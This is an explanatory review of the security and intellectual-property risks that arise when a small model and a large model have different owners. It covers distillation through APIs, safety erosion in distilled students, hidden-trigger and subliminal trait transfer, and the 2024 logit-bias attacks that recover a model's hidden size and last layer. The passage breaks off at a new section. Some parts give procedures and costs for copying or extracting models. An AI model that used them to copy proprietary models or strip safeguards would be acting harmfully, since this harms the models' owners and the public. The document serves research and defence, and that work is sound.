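# Security and intellectual-property risks when a small model and a large model have different owners

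## What does each owner have to protect, and what passes between the models?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. The most capable models are expensive to build and run, and the companies that own them mostly keep them on their own servers and sell access. Many other organisations run their own smaller model, on a phone, in a hospital or inside a product, and connect it to a large one. The *provider* owns the large model, and the *client* owns the small model and uses the large one.

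The two models are worth combining because each has something the other lacks. *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding* (2026) paired a small model that had access to private context with a 72-billion-parameter model that received only the public question when run alone. The pair reached 59.6 per cent accuracy on the MEDPRIV test set, against 44.5 per cent for the better of the two alone, and 70.8 per cent against 55.9 per cent on a second set, COMMPRIV. But this gain requires one owner to send information to the other, and that information can leak or be used for another purpose.

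### Basic terms

A model's *weights* (also called parameters) are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights and knows how they fit together can run the model on suitable hardware without its owner's help or knowledge.

The model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits *z* into probabilities. The probability of token *i* is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all tokens *j*. For example, if there are only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The system picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The logits reveal more about the model than the finished text does, because they also show how close the other tokens came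 to being picked. Some models also write out intermediate steps, called a *reasoning trace*, before the answer, and providers often hide or summarise them.

*Fine-tuning* means further training on a smaller set of examples, usually for one task or field. Changing every weight takes a lot of computing power, so many developers instead train an *adapter*, a small set of added weights that specialises the model. In the most common kind, LoRA, the original weights stay frozen and training adjusts two thin matrices whose product is added to a large weight matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 LoRA adapter for it holds 65,536. An adapter does little without the model it was trained for, but it contains much of what was learned from the fine-tuning data.

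An *API* (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another. When a model is offered through an API, the client sends text and gets text back, and the weights stay on the provider's servers. *Ten Challenging Problems in Federated Foundation Models* (Fan, Gu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts closed models such as GPT-4, which outsiders can typically reach only through an API, with open models such as LLaMA, whose weights anyone can obtain and modify.

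"Small" has no fixed meaning. *A Survey on Collaborative Mechanisms Between Large and Small Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts small models at millions to a few hundred million parameters, yet one of its leading examples is an Apple model for phones with about 3 billion. *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of systems, some of which use Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. It is the small partner of a 70-billion-parameter model in one row, the large partner of still smaller models in another, and both in a third. Absolute size matters little for questions of ownership. It matters more that one party's model is stronger and the other party wants some of that strength.

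### How the models are joined

*When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) sorts collaboration methods by the depth of access they need: the API alone, exchanged text, logits, or weights. Methods that need deeper access also need the models to be more similar. *MoCo* (2026), a toolkit for this kind of research, notes that averaging next-token probabilities works only if the models share a vocabulary, and that merging weights often requires the same architecture. Two companies that built their models separately will rarely meet either condition, which is one reason most commercial traffic between models is plain text.

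In the simplest arrangement, the client calls the provider's API. The small model may prepare the request, for example by removing names from a medical letter, and may finish the answer after the API returns it.

A router sends only hard queries to the large model. Some routers decide from the query alone. In a cascade, the small model answers first, and the query goes to the large model only if that answer looks poor. FrugalGPT, an early cascade, trained a separate model to score answers and passed on queries whose answers scored below a threshold. The provider sees less of the client's traffic, but the queries it does see reveal what the client's model cannot do. The client collects the large model's answers to those queries, which are valuable training material. Wang and colleagues describe training methods that seek out examples on which the large model is confident and the small one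 is not.

*Speculative decoding* divides the work more finely. The small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass, which is faster than producing them one at a time. The system keeps the draft up to the first rejected token, replaces that token and continues. If the two models have different owners, the client learns at each rejection what the large model would have written instead.

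A client without the hardware to tune a large model can send its examples to the provider, which tunes and runs the model. The provider then holds both the client's data and the tuned weights.

The provider can also install a small model on the client's machines. *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) examines one such model, which ships with macOS 27 and has 20 billion parameters, of which it uses between 1 and 4 billion at a time. Apple's licence bars decompiling, disassembling and reverse engineering, so Simon opened no model files and studied the model from the outside, using evidence such as its file reads, memory and power use, and answers to prompts. The weights are nevertheless stored on every Mac that runs the model.

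Finally, the two sides can exchange adapters or logits. In *FedMKT* (2024), the provider and the clients each train an adapter for their own model on a shared public dataset. Knowledge is then transferred in both directions, with a filter that keeps only what improves the receiving model. The *Federated Co-tuning Framework for Large and Small Language Models* (2024) exchanges the adapters themselves. The clients jointly train one adapter, the server transfers knowledge between it and the large model in both directions, and the updated adapter goes back to the clients. Related methods add the changes in a small model's logits to a large model's logits, or give the client an *emulator*, a compressed and weaker version of the large model, to use for tuning.

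| Arrangement | What crosses the boundary | What the provider could misuse | What the client could misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client calls the API | Prompts one way; answers, sometimes with reasoning or some probabilities, the other | Prompts and any data in them | Answers and reasoning, as training data |
| Router sends hard queries only | The same, for fewer and harder queries | Prompts, and the pattern of the small model's failures | Answers chosen where its own model is weak |
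| Small model drafts, large one checks | Context and draft tokens; corrections, sometimes logits | Context, and samples of the small model's behaviour | Token-by-token corrections |
| Provider hosts the client's tuned model | Training examples and prompts; answers | The examples and the tuned weights or adapter | Answers, as training data |
| Provider installs a small model with the client | Whole weights of the small model | Usage data, if the software reports any | The weights: copying, altering, inspecting |
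| Exchange of adapters or logits | Adapters or logits, often both ways | The client's adapter, and traces of its data | Logits, or adapters that reflect the large model |

A single product can fit several rows. Mendes (2026), in *Apple’s third-generation Foundation Models explained*, counts five models in Apple's current family, some on the device and some in the cloud. The most capable, according to Apple, runs on NVIDIA processors in Google's cloud. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* reports that Apple refined its cloud models with data from Google's frontier models. So Google owns a stronger model that Apple learned from and also runs the hardware that holds Apple's weights, while Apple's customers hold the weights of its smaller models.

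### What an owner can lose

An owner loses the most when someone copies the model's weights. That person can then run the model without paying, tune it, remove its safeguards and study it, and the owner cannot recall the copy. A thief might take the weights from a server or a device. An attacker can also work out part of a model from its answers to queries, which is *model extraction* in the strict sense.

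A copier can also reproduce the large model's behaviour by training its own model on the large model's answers. This process is called *distillation*, in which the large model is the *teacher* and the copier's model is the *student*. The student has its own weights and possibly a quite different architecture, and it may match the teacher on one task but trail it on the rest. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) uses "extraction" both for recovering a model's parameters or architecture and for copying its functionality, but treats the two as separate categories. The survey describes general functionality extraction as working through authorised access, so the copier can be an ordinary paying customer.

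An owner also suffers a loss when someone uses its model's outputs in ways it forbade, whether or not the copying succeeds. A client whose contract forbids training on a provider's answers breaks the contract by doing so, even if the resulting model is useless. If the owner agrees, the same training does no wrong, as in the arrangement between Apple and Google. Distillation without the permission of the teacher's owner is called *adversarial distillation*, though the training procedure can be the same as in the permitted kind.

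The client can suffer all three as well. A provider that hosts a tuned model holds the client's adapted weights, and one that keeps prompts could train on them and acquire the client's speciality. *Grounding Foundation Models through Federated Transfer Learning* (Kang, Fan and colleagues, 2023) lists the data and models of both the server and the client as things to protect.

Protecting one of these assets does not protect the others. In *Federated Domain-Specific Knowledge Transfer on Large Language Models Using Synthetic Data*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) assume that the client cannot send its private records and that the server is "reluctant to transfer excessive knowledge". In their design, the client sends only artificial examples that resemble its records, and the server needs to grant only API access. This keeps the provider's weights private but still passes on some of the large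 model's behaviour, because the client uses the large model's answers to improve its own model. The provider can only limit how much it shares and choose who receives it.

### Who might take it

The mildest adversary in the security literature is the *honest-but-curious*, or semi-honest, partner. It follows the agreed procedure but tries to infer what it can from the data it receives. *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration* (2026) assumes that every server outside the user's device is honest-but-curious and may try to reconstruct the input or deduce the result, even by pooling observations with another server. *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar assumption and lists what the provider should not receive, including raw prompts and the client's adapter weights.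 The provider still receives intermediate numbers computed from the user's text, because the large model needs them to do its part, and the design has no formal privacy guarantee.

This describes a reputable provider handling a client's records reasonably well, but not a client that wants the provider's abilities. A client that asks ordinary questions and saves the answers is following the technical procedure exactly, but it breaks the contract if it then trains a forbidden model on them. Such a client therefore belongs with the partners who break the rules, even though no check on the procedure would catch it.

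Kang and colleagues describe malicious participants who tamper with the procedure by altering training updates or the model's architecture, either to extract private information or to damage the other side's model. *Among Us* (2026) examines malicious models in collaborations at all four levels of access, from API calls to merged weights, so even a partner that contributes only text deserves some suspicion.

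Outsiders, who have no agreement with either owner, include thieves who attack either owner's servers and eavesdroppers who record, replay or change messages on the network. A cloud host only partly fits this group. It has a contract with one of the owners and no role in the exchange between the models, but it controls the machine that holds the weights. Apple states that its processing in Google's cloud gives users the same privacy guarantees as its own servers do. Keeping an owner's weights secret from the host is a separate problem, and the usual approach relies on *trusted execution environments*, areas of a processor that keep code and data hidden from the machine's operator.

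### How ownership entered the research

Work on combining small and large models began with concerns about cost, speed and privacy, and the two 2025 surveys still reflect them. Chen and colleagues organize the field by mechanism, and Wang and colleagues by goal: performance, cost, privacy between cloud and device, and trustworthiness. On security, the first survey covers leaks of user data, amplified bias and new points of attack. It describes distillation from a teacher that is "often proprietary" but does not discuss whether the teacher's owner would object. The second survey ends with five research directions, including shared repositories, better benchmarks and provable privacy, but none concerns who owns the models.

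Ownership became an issue through work on *federated learning*, a technique in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. Each trains on its own records and shares only the changes to the model. Ordinarily, every participant needs a copy of the model, which is harmless if the model isn't secret but not if it is a commercial large model. Kang and colleagues point out that clients risk their privacy if they send their data to the provider, while the provider risks its ownership if it sends its model to the clients. Federated learning, the standard way to avoid the first risk, creates the second because it gives clients the model.

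*Integration of Large Language Models and Federated Learning* (2023) listed "model property rights issues" among the field's open challenges and proposed watermarks as a remedy. Later that year, Kang and colleagues named model ownership as one of four obstacles and called its protection "under-explored", since most of the work they reviewed defended data against curious partners. By 2025, Fan and colleagues listed the field's two main security threats as privacy attacks and the theft of local data and models. *A Survey on Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) warned that sending models to clients inherently raises the risk of leaking intellectual property. The theft these papers discuss is mostly of weights that a participant received for training. A customer with API access can copy what a model does without receiving its weights.

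## How does a small model learn from a large model's answers?

To copy a large model through its API, a client needs only prompts, the model's answers and a small model of its own to train. The training can be the same as in permitted distillation, though a developer distilling its own large model usually sees more of that model's output.

### The procedure

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) trained Meta's Llama-3 8B to imitate the medical model Meditron-7B, which they queried as an outside customer would. The two models are about the same size, but the steps would not change if the imitated model were much larger.

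The copier first chooses the prompts, which largely determine what the student can learn. Jahan and Sun took 48,000 medical questions from public datasets. A copier without a ready set of questions can ask a model to write them. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) started with ten question-and-answer pairs. They showed ChatGPT five at a time and asked for similar ones until they had 6,000 more.

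Next the copier sends the prompts to the large model and saves its answers. Some copiers can skip the API, because users post so many chatbot answers online. Gudibande and colleagues gathered tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations this way. A developer can also train on another model's answers by accident. The Chinese company DeepSeek states in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

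The third step is filtering. Jahan and Sun drew 25,000 pairs at random, but when a problem has a checkable answer, the copier can ask the teacher the same question several times and keep only the correct attempts. The student then trains on better work than the teacher produces on average. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys projects that tried to reproduce DeepSeek's R1 model. One used 79,000 samples and another 1.4 million, and several discarded wrong solutions.

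In training, an algorithm adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's text more probable. Jahan and Sun trained only a rank-8 LoRA adapter, in three passes through the data on one GPU, and put the cost of the whole attack at about $12. The copier then tests the student on questions it has not seen and compares its answers with those of the teacher and of the student before training. The second comparison is needed to distinguish abilities the student gained in training from abilities it already had.

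### Probabilities, text or grades

The teacher's probabilities for every possible next token are the most detailed signal. Suppose a text begins "Take the tablets with" and only three continuations are possible. The teacher gives "food" a probability of 0.7, "water" 0.2 and "milk" 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The usual loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* from the teacher's probabilities *p* to the student's *q*:

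KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

The loss here is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693, or about 0.085 *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. The loss is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match.

Many developers also divide both models' logits by a *temperature* *T* before converting them to probabilities, so that *p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*), and multiply the loss by *T*² to keep the training steps about the same size. The calculation above uses *T* = 1. At *T* = 2, the teacher's probabilities flatten to about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, and the unlikely tokens count for more.

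A single sampled word gives the student much less information than the full probabilities. With the full probabilities, one training step pushes the student's logit for "food" up in proportion to 0.2 and the other two down in proportion to 0.1 each, which are the gaps between the two models' probabilities. If the student is trained only on the teacher's sampled word "food", the step pushes "food" up in proportion to 0.5 and the others down in proportion to 0.3 and 0.2. That step doesn't reflect the teacher's preference for "water" over "milk". Three times in ten, the teacher will write "water" or "milk" instead, and the student's probability for "food" will go down. Over many samples from the same beginning, these pushes average out to the gaps between the models' probabilities, but long texts rarely repeat a beginning, so the student needs far more data.

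In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) credit this insight to Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who called the full probabilities "soft targets" in 2015. The loss used by Budathoki's group gives equal weight to the divergence and to ordinary training on reference answers. Not every student gains much from the full probabilities. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), matching the teacher's probabilities raised a 0.6-billion-parameter student's score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, by 4.30 points. It left a 4-billion-parameter student's score unchanged and lowered an 8-billion-parameter student's by 1.03 points.

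Outsiders usually get only the teacher's text and seldom its full probabilities. Training on that text means minimising the sum of −ln *q* over the teacher's tokens, where *q* is the student's probability for each token given everything before it. Text gives less detail per token than the full probabilities, but its length can make up for this, since a reasoning trace may run to thousands of tokens and show every step of a solution.

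The client can also let the student write its own answers and have the teacher grade them. The grades serve as rewards in *reinforcement learning* (RL), which makes highly rewarded answers more probable. DeepSeek's method, GRPO, samples several answers to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a teacher graded four answers 9, 7, 7 and 5, the first would get about +1.41, the middle two 0 and the last about −1.41. DeepSeek mostly took its rewards from automatic checks, but the arithmetic is the same for a teacher's grades. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes rivals asking a strong model to explain its grading in full. It also describes a variant in which a third model learns to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's, and the student is rewarded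 for answers that the third model cannot distinguish from the teacher's.

Training a student model on scores of its own attempts can work better than having it imitate the teacher's responses, even when the student can reach the teacher only through messages. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student could consult the teacher during long tasks and was later tested without it. The student reached 59.8 when trained on scores of its own attempts, and 55.4 when trained to imitate the responses it had received.

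### From copied style to copied reasoning

In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues found that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style but did not improve in factual knowledge. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Crowd workers judged about 70 per cent of the best model's outputs to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the most heavily trained model also did so 81 per cent of the time, up from 13 per cent before training. But on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after broad imitation training, while ChatGPT scored 31.

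In the same study, imitating one narrow skill worked with a small dataset and simple methods, which is a warning for providers. When the researchers trained the same model on the 6,000 synthetic examples written to resemble Natural Questions, its score rose to 27.

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, writes a long reasoning trace before answering. DeepSeek trained smaller models on 804,745 samples of its outputs: 395,285 in mathematics, 211,129 in programming, 20,519 in science and logic, and 177,812 general ones. For the reasoning problems, it generated several responses per prompt, kept only the correct ones, and removed traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. The samples average 5,355 tokens each, for a total of about 4.3 billion, nearly thirty times the size of the largest dataset in the 2023 study.

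The students were open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for more than 10,000 steps using only reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt in a school mathematics competition (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming contests (LiveCodeBench).

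| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Distilled Llama, 70B | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen, 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

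On every test, the distilled 32-billion-parameter model beat the one that had learned by trial and error. Even the smallest distilled model beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics, though not at science or programming. The distilled models had learned more than style. However, DeepSeek was distilling its own model, R1, so it had every reasoning trace in full and could sample from intermediate versions of the model. A rival using an API that hides the reasoning has neither advantage.

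R1's recipe added reasoning traces and checked answers to the 2023 one, and used more data and stronger students. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the traces. They had a 235-billion-parameter Qwen teacher answer the same prompts once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off, then trained students of five sizes on each set of answers. With 1.3 million general-purpose examples, the traces raised a 14-billion-parameter student's score on open-ended mathematics from 53.6 to 74.7, compared with the teacher's 92.1. On general multiple-choice questions, the same student came within five points of the teacher. But the traces were 5 to 20 times longer than plain answers, and a larger student trained on plain answers with the same compute usually did as well or better. The teacher and students all came from Alibaba, but the main findings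 held when the researchers paired an NVIDIA teacher with Google's Gemma students.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) used commercial teachers and a student with a different owner, training Llama-3.2-3B on traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the student's score rose from 0.76 per cent to between 52 and 55 per cent. Some of this gain may come from learning how to set out an answer, but training on questions and final answers alone, which also teaches the format, raised the score to only 3.43 per cent. On the harder MATH problems, the traces helped much less. The student scored 12 to 16 per cent with them and 11 per cent with final answers alone.

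### Do the teacher's safeguards come along?

The Frontier Model Forum warns that distilled models can keep strong coding abilities "while having learned little, if any" of the teacher's safety training. If so, copying would be a public danger as well as a commercial loss. A student trained on a model's answers certainly doesn't acquire safeguards that run outside the model, such as the risk-control system that DeepSeek tested with R1. DeepSeek used *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. R1 gave unsafe responses to 85.9 per cent of them when it ran alone and to 4.3 per cent when the separate system screened the conversation.

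It is less clear whether trained-in refusals transfer. Gudibande and colleagues found that they did, at least in part. Their students became less toxic as they were trained on more of ChatGPT's conversations, which included its refusals. The students started as raw text predictors with no safety training, so they had no existing safety behavior to lose.

Jahan and Sun trained their student only on harmless answers, but it became much less safe. On 50 prompts asking for dangerous medical help, it gave unsafe answers to 86 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for the original Llama-3 before training and 66 per cent for the teacher. Because the teacher was also poorly safeguarded, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a student would fail to learn a well-safeguarded teacher's restraint.

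Budathoki and colleagues saw the same erosion with better-protected teachers. They distilled safety-trained Llama, Gemma and Qwen models into smaller, also safety-trained ones, using about 15,000 everyday instructions. Formatting the examples as chats weakened safety most. Gemma's rate of harmful compliance rose from 16 to 51 per cent on the SORRY-Bench test, and Llama's rose from 12 to 40 per cent on HarmBench. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same dataset's reference answers, with no teacher involved, raised Gemma's rate to 53 per cent, so in that case the cause was further training on harmless chat rather than distillation in particular. For Llama on HarmBench, distillation was clearly worse than ordinary fine-tuning, which raised the rate to 22.5 per cent.

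Training a small model on a large model's refusals and other cautious answers can make it easier to jailbreak. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on the responses of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. The jailbreak success rate rose from 5.0 to 21.6 per cent for Gemma-2-2B and from 5.7 to 8.3 per cent for Qwen3-8B, while Llama's small rise was not statistically significant. About a third of o1-mini's responses were "boundary" cases that discussed a sensitive subject carefully without giving harmful help. Removing these reduced the damage, and two of the three models ended up safer than before training. The small models may have learned to engage with sensitive subjects without learning the limits o1-mini kept to.

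*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) offers a reason why refusals transfer poorly from teacher to student. The teachers in its experiments were trained to refuse whenever a hidden trigger appeared. Students trained on the teachers' text picked up broader properties but little of this refusal behaviour, while students trained on logits could pick up considerably more of it. Refusal is conditional, so text from prompts that don't trigger it contains few signs of it.

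Bad dispositions can be easier to pass on. *Imprinting* (2026) built teachers with a general readiness to accept harm and found that students acquired it from data containing no harmful requests or refusals. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), a model distilled from a reasoning teacher had a toxicity rate of 20.3 per cent on harmless prompts, close to the 17.7 per cent of an ordinary instruction-tuned model. Distillation also reduced leaks of private information, but it raised the rate of stereotyped answers from 4.9 to 10.5 per cent.

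The industry's warning is broadly right about the outcome but oversimplifies the process. A student model tends not to learn refusals that its prompts never triggered in the large model, and it can lose restraint it already had. In either case, its new owner would have to test it and train it for safety again.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported *subliminal learning*, in which a student model can pick up a teacher's trait from data that doesn't mention it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output containing something other than numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often than it did before fine-tuning,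 although no training example mentioned an animal.

Subliminal learning generally requires the teacher and student to share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of preferences for cats, dogs and tigers in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, which belong to different model families. There may be exceptions, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits transferred between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects.

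Even with a shared base, the result of the number experiment depends on the training setup. Nief and colleagues found that the effect peaked at certain adapter sizes and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the *system prompt*, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. One Qwen student named wolves 50 per cent of the time under the system prompt used in training and 13 per cent with none, against 9 per cent before training. The evidence for other channels is harder to dismiss. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that AI agents' unsafe habits passed to students of 14 and 32 billion parameters even after the training data was filtered. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a student only on its own outputs, each scored once by a judge model, and the judge's hidden preference reached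 the student through the scores. They did not detect transfer when the judge was built on a different model from the student.

The risk from data that looks meaningless seems low when two companies built their models separately. It is higher when both models started from the same open model, or when a client tunes a provider's hosted model on that model's own outputs. In those cases, removing objectionable examples does not guarantee that the small model will be free of the large model's unwanted traits.

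### What holds a student back

The most obvious limit on what a student model can learn is its size. In Boizard and colleagues' experiment, training on reasoning traces instead of plain answers added 21 points in open-ended mathematics for the 14-billion-parameter student but fewer than 5 for the 0.5-billion-parameter one, which also lost 6 points on general multiple-choice questions. The smaller students often wrote long traces that repeated the problem or made no progress. The quality of the base model also matters, since DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen slightly outscored the 70-billion-parameter Llama on the mathematics competition.

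A student also learns little about subjects its prompts leave out, and it may get worse at them. When Boizard and colleagues trained the smallest student on mathematical reasoning alone, it scored 8.2 on general open-ended tasks, compared with 31.8 for one trained on plain answers to the same mathematical questions. At 14 billion parameters, the loss was only 1.6 points. Someone copying a single skill needs only a narrow set of prompts, but matching a large model on every subject means querying it about nearly everything, which costs more and is harder to hide.

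The last limit is that the student trains by continuing text the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including mistakes the teacher would not have made, and it has had no practice at recovering from them. *On-policy distillation* addresses this by having the teacher assign probabilities to text the student has written. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used a version of the student that had already been through reinforcement learning as the teacher, and the students recovered on average 85 per cent of the teacher's 7.55-point gain. Training reduced the divergence between student and teacher on the student's own text from about 0.025 to about 0.019 nats per token, so small average differences per token can go with large differences in results. The study found that the teacher's closeness to the student mattered more than the teacher's strength. This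 favours a developer teaching its own models over a rival learning from an unfamiliar one. The method also needs probabilities that most APIs do not return.

A student can instead be trained by reinforcement learning, with automatic checks in place of a teacher. DeepSeek's early attempts to train small models this way from the start mostly failed because the models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. Distillation can first make a small model competent enough for this training. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on its distilled models, but said that doing so could substantially improve them. It added that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning, and anyone copying a model would have to pay for both themselves.

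## How much of a model's weights can be recovered by querying it?

Researchers have recovered one layer of a commercial language model through its API, but only up to an unknown transformation. The attack cost a few dollars on small models and relied on two API features that the largest providers have since restricted. Nobody has shown how to recover the remaining layers of a modern language model from its answers. Someone who only wants to copy the model's abilities can train on its answers instead.

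### Why logits reveal the last layer

A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers to produce a list of *h* numbers, the *hidden vector*, where *h* is the model's *hidden size*, or width. The last layer multiplies the hidden vector by a matrix *W*, which has one row for each vocabulary token, and each row produces one logit. A model with a hidden size of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 therefore computes 100,000 logits from 4,096 numbers, so most of the logits depend on the others.

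A toy model with a hidden size of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens shows the effect. The client sees only the last three columns of this table, which hold the logits for three prompts.

| Token | Row of *W* | Prompt 1, hidden vector (1, 2) | Prompt 2, hidden vector (3, 1) | Prompt 3, hidden vector (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
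| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| E | (−1, 1) | 1 | −2 | −3 |

The third column of logits is the second minus the first. Any further prompt would also give some combination of the first two columns, because every pair of numbers is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The five logits therefore vary in only two dimensions, so the client can work out that the hidden size is 2 without seeing any hidden vectors.

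For a real model, the client stacks the logits from thousands of prompts into a table and applies a *singular value decomposition*, a standard calculation of how many independent directions the table contains and how strong each one is. In the toy example, these strengths, or singular values, are about 9.49, 4.47 and 0. Rounding errors in a real model turn the zeros into small positive numbers, so the client looks for a sharp drop in the singular values.

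The same calculation also recovers *W*, up to multiplication by an unknown invertible *h* × *h* matrix *G*. The logits stay the same if *W* is replaced by *WG* and every hidden vector is multiplied by *G*⁻¹. For example, doubling every number in *W* and halving every hidden vector leaves the logits unchanged. The client therefore gets *WG* and cannot determine *G*.

### The attacks of 2024

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and three universities, turned this argument into an attack on commercial models. The researchers first tested the attack on six open models whose hidden sizes they could check. The attack found the hidden size to within one for five of the six. For the small version of GPT-2, it reported 757 instead of 768, and the researchers found that this model effectively uses only 757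 of its dimensions.

No commercial API returned all the logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities, for the five most likely tokens. It also accepted a *logit bias*, a number added to the logits of tokens the client chooses, usually to encourage or block certain words. Together these two features expose every logit. For prompt 1 in the toy model, C is the most likely token with a logit of 3, and D has a logit of 0. If the client adds 10 to D's logit, D becomes the most likely token. The API then returns log-probabilities for D and C that differ by 7, and subtracting the bias of 10 shows that D's original logit is 3 below C's. This works because converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from every token's logit, which leaves the differences between tokens unchanged.

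With five tokens on view and one of them serving as the reference, each query reveals four new logits. A vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 25,000 queries per prompt. Finding the hidden size alone is much cheaper, because the client needs the logits of only slightly more than *h* tokens. Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five OpenAI models, with these results:

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the last layer |
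|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had approved the tests. It confirmed that all five sizes were right and asked the group not to publish the two GPT-3.5 sizes. The group recovered the full matrix only for ada and babbage, and afterwards deleted the data.

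In a post also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the group says it thought of the method in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when it realised the method would work on commercial APIs. It warned the affected providers that December. Google changed its API after the customary 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited queries that combine a logit bias with log-probabilities, which makes the attack more expensive but still possible. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models were not exposed.

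*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently identified the same weakness. In February 2024, the team collected nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true hidden size was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and any faulty outputs would add false dimensions. From that they inferred that the model used roughly 7 billion parameters at a time, but this estimate is much weaker than the measurement because it relies on most known models of that width having about that many.

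Finlayson and colleagues also showed that once a client has collected a first batch of logits, it needs fewer API calls to get later ones. In the toy model, a client that has studied two prompts knows that C's logit is always A's plus B's, and can compute C, D and E from A and B alone. The team estimated that, for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, this shortcut would cut the API calls needed for each new set of logits from about 25,000 to 800. The pattern can also be used to identify a model, because even a small update to the last layer changes the pattern. A client could use this to check whether a provider had quietly replaced a model, or whether a company was selling someone else's open model as its own.

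### How much of the model that is

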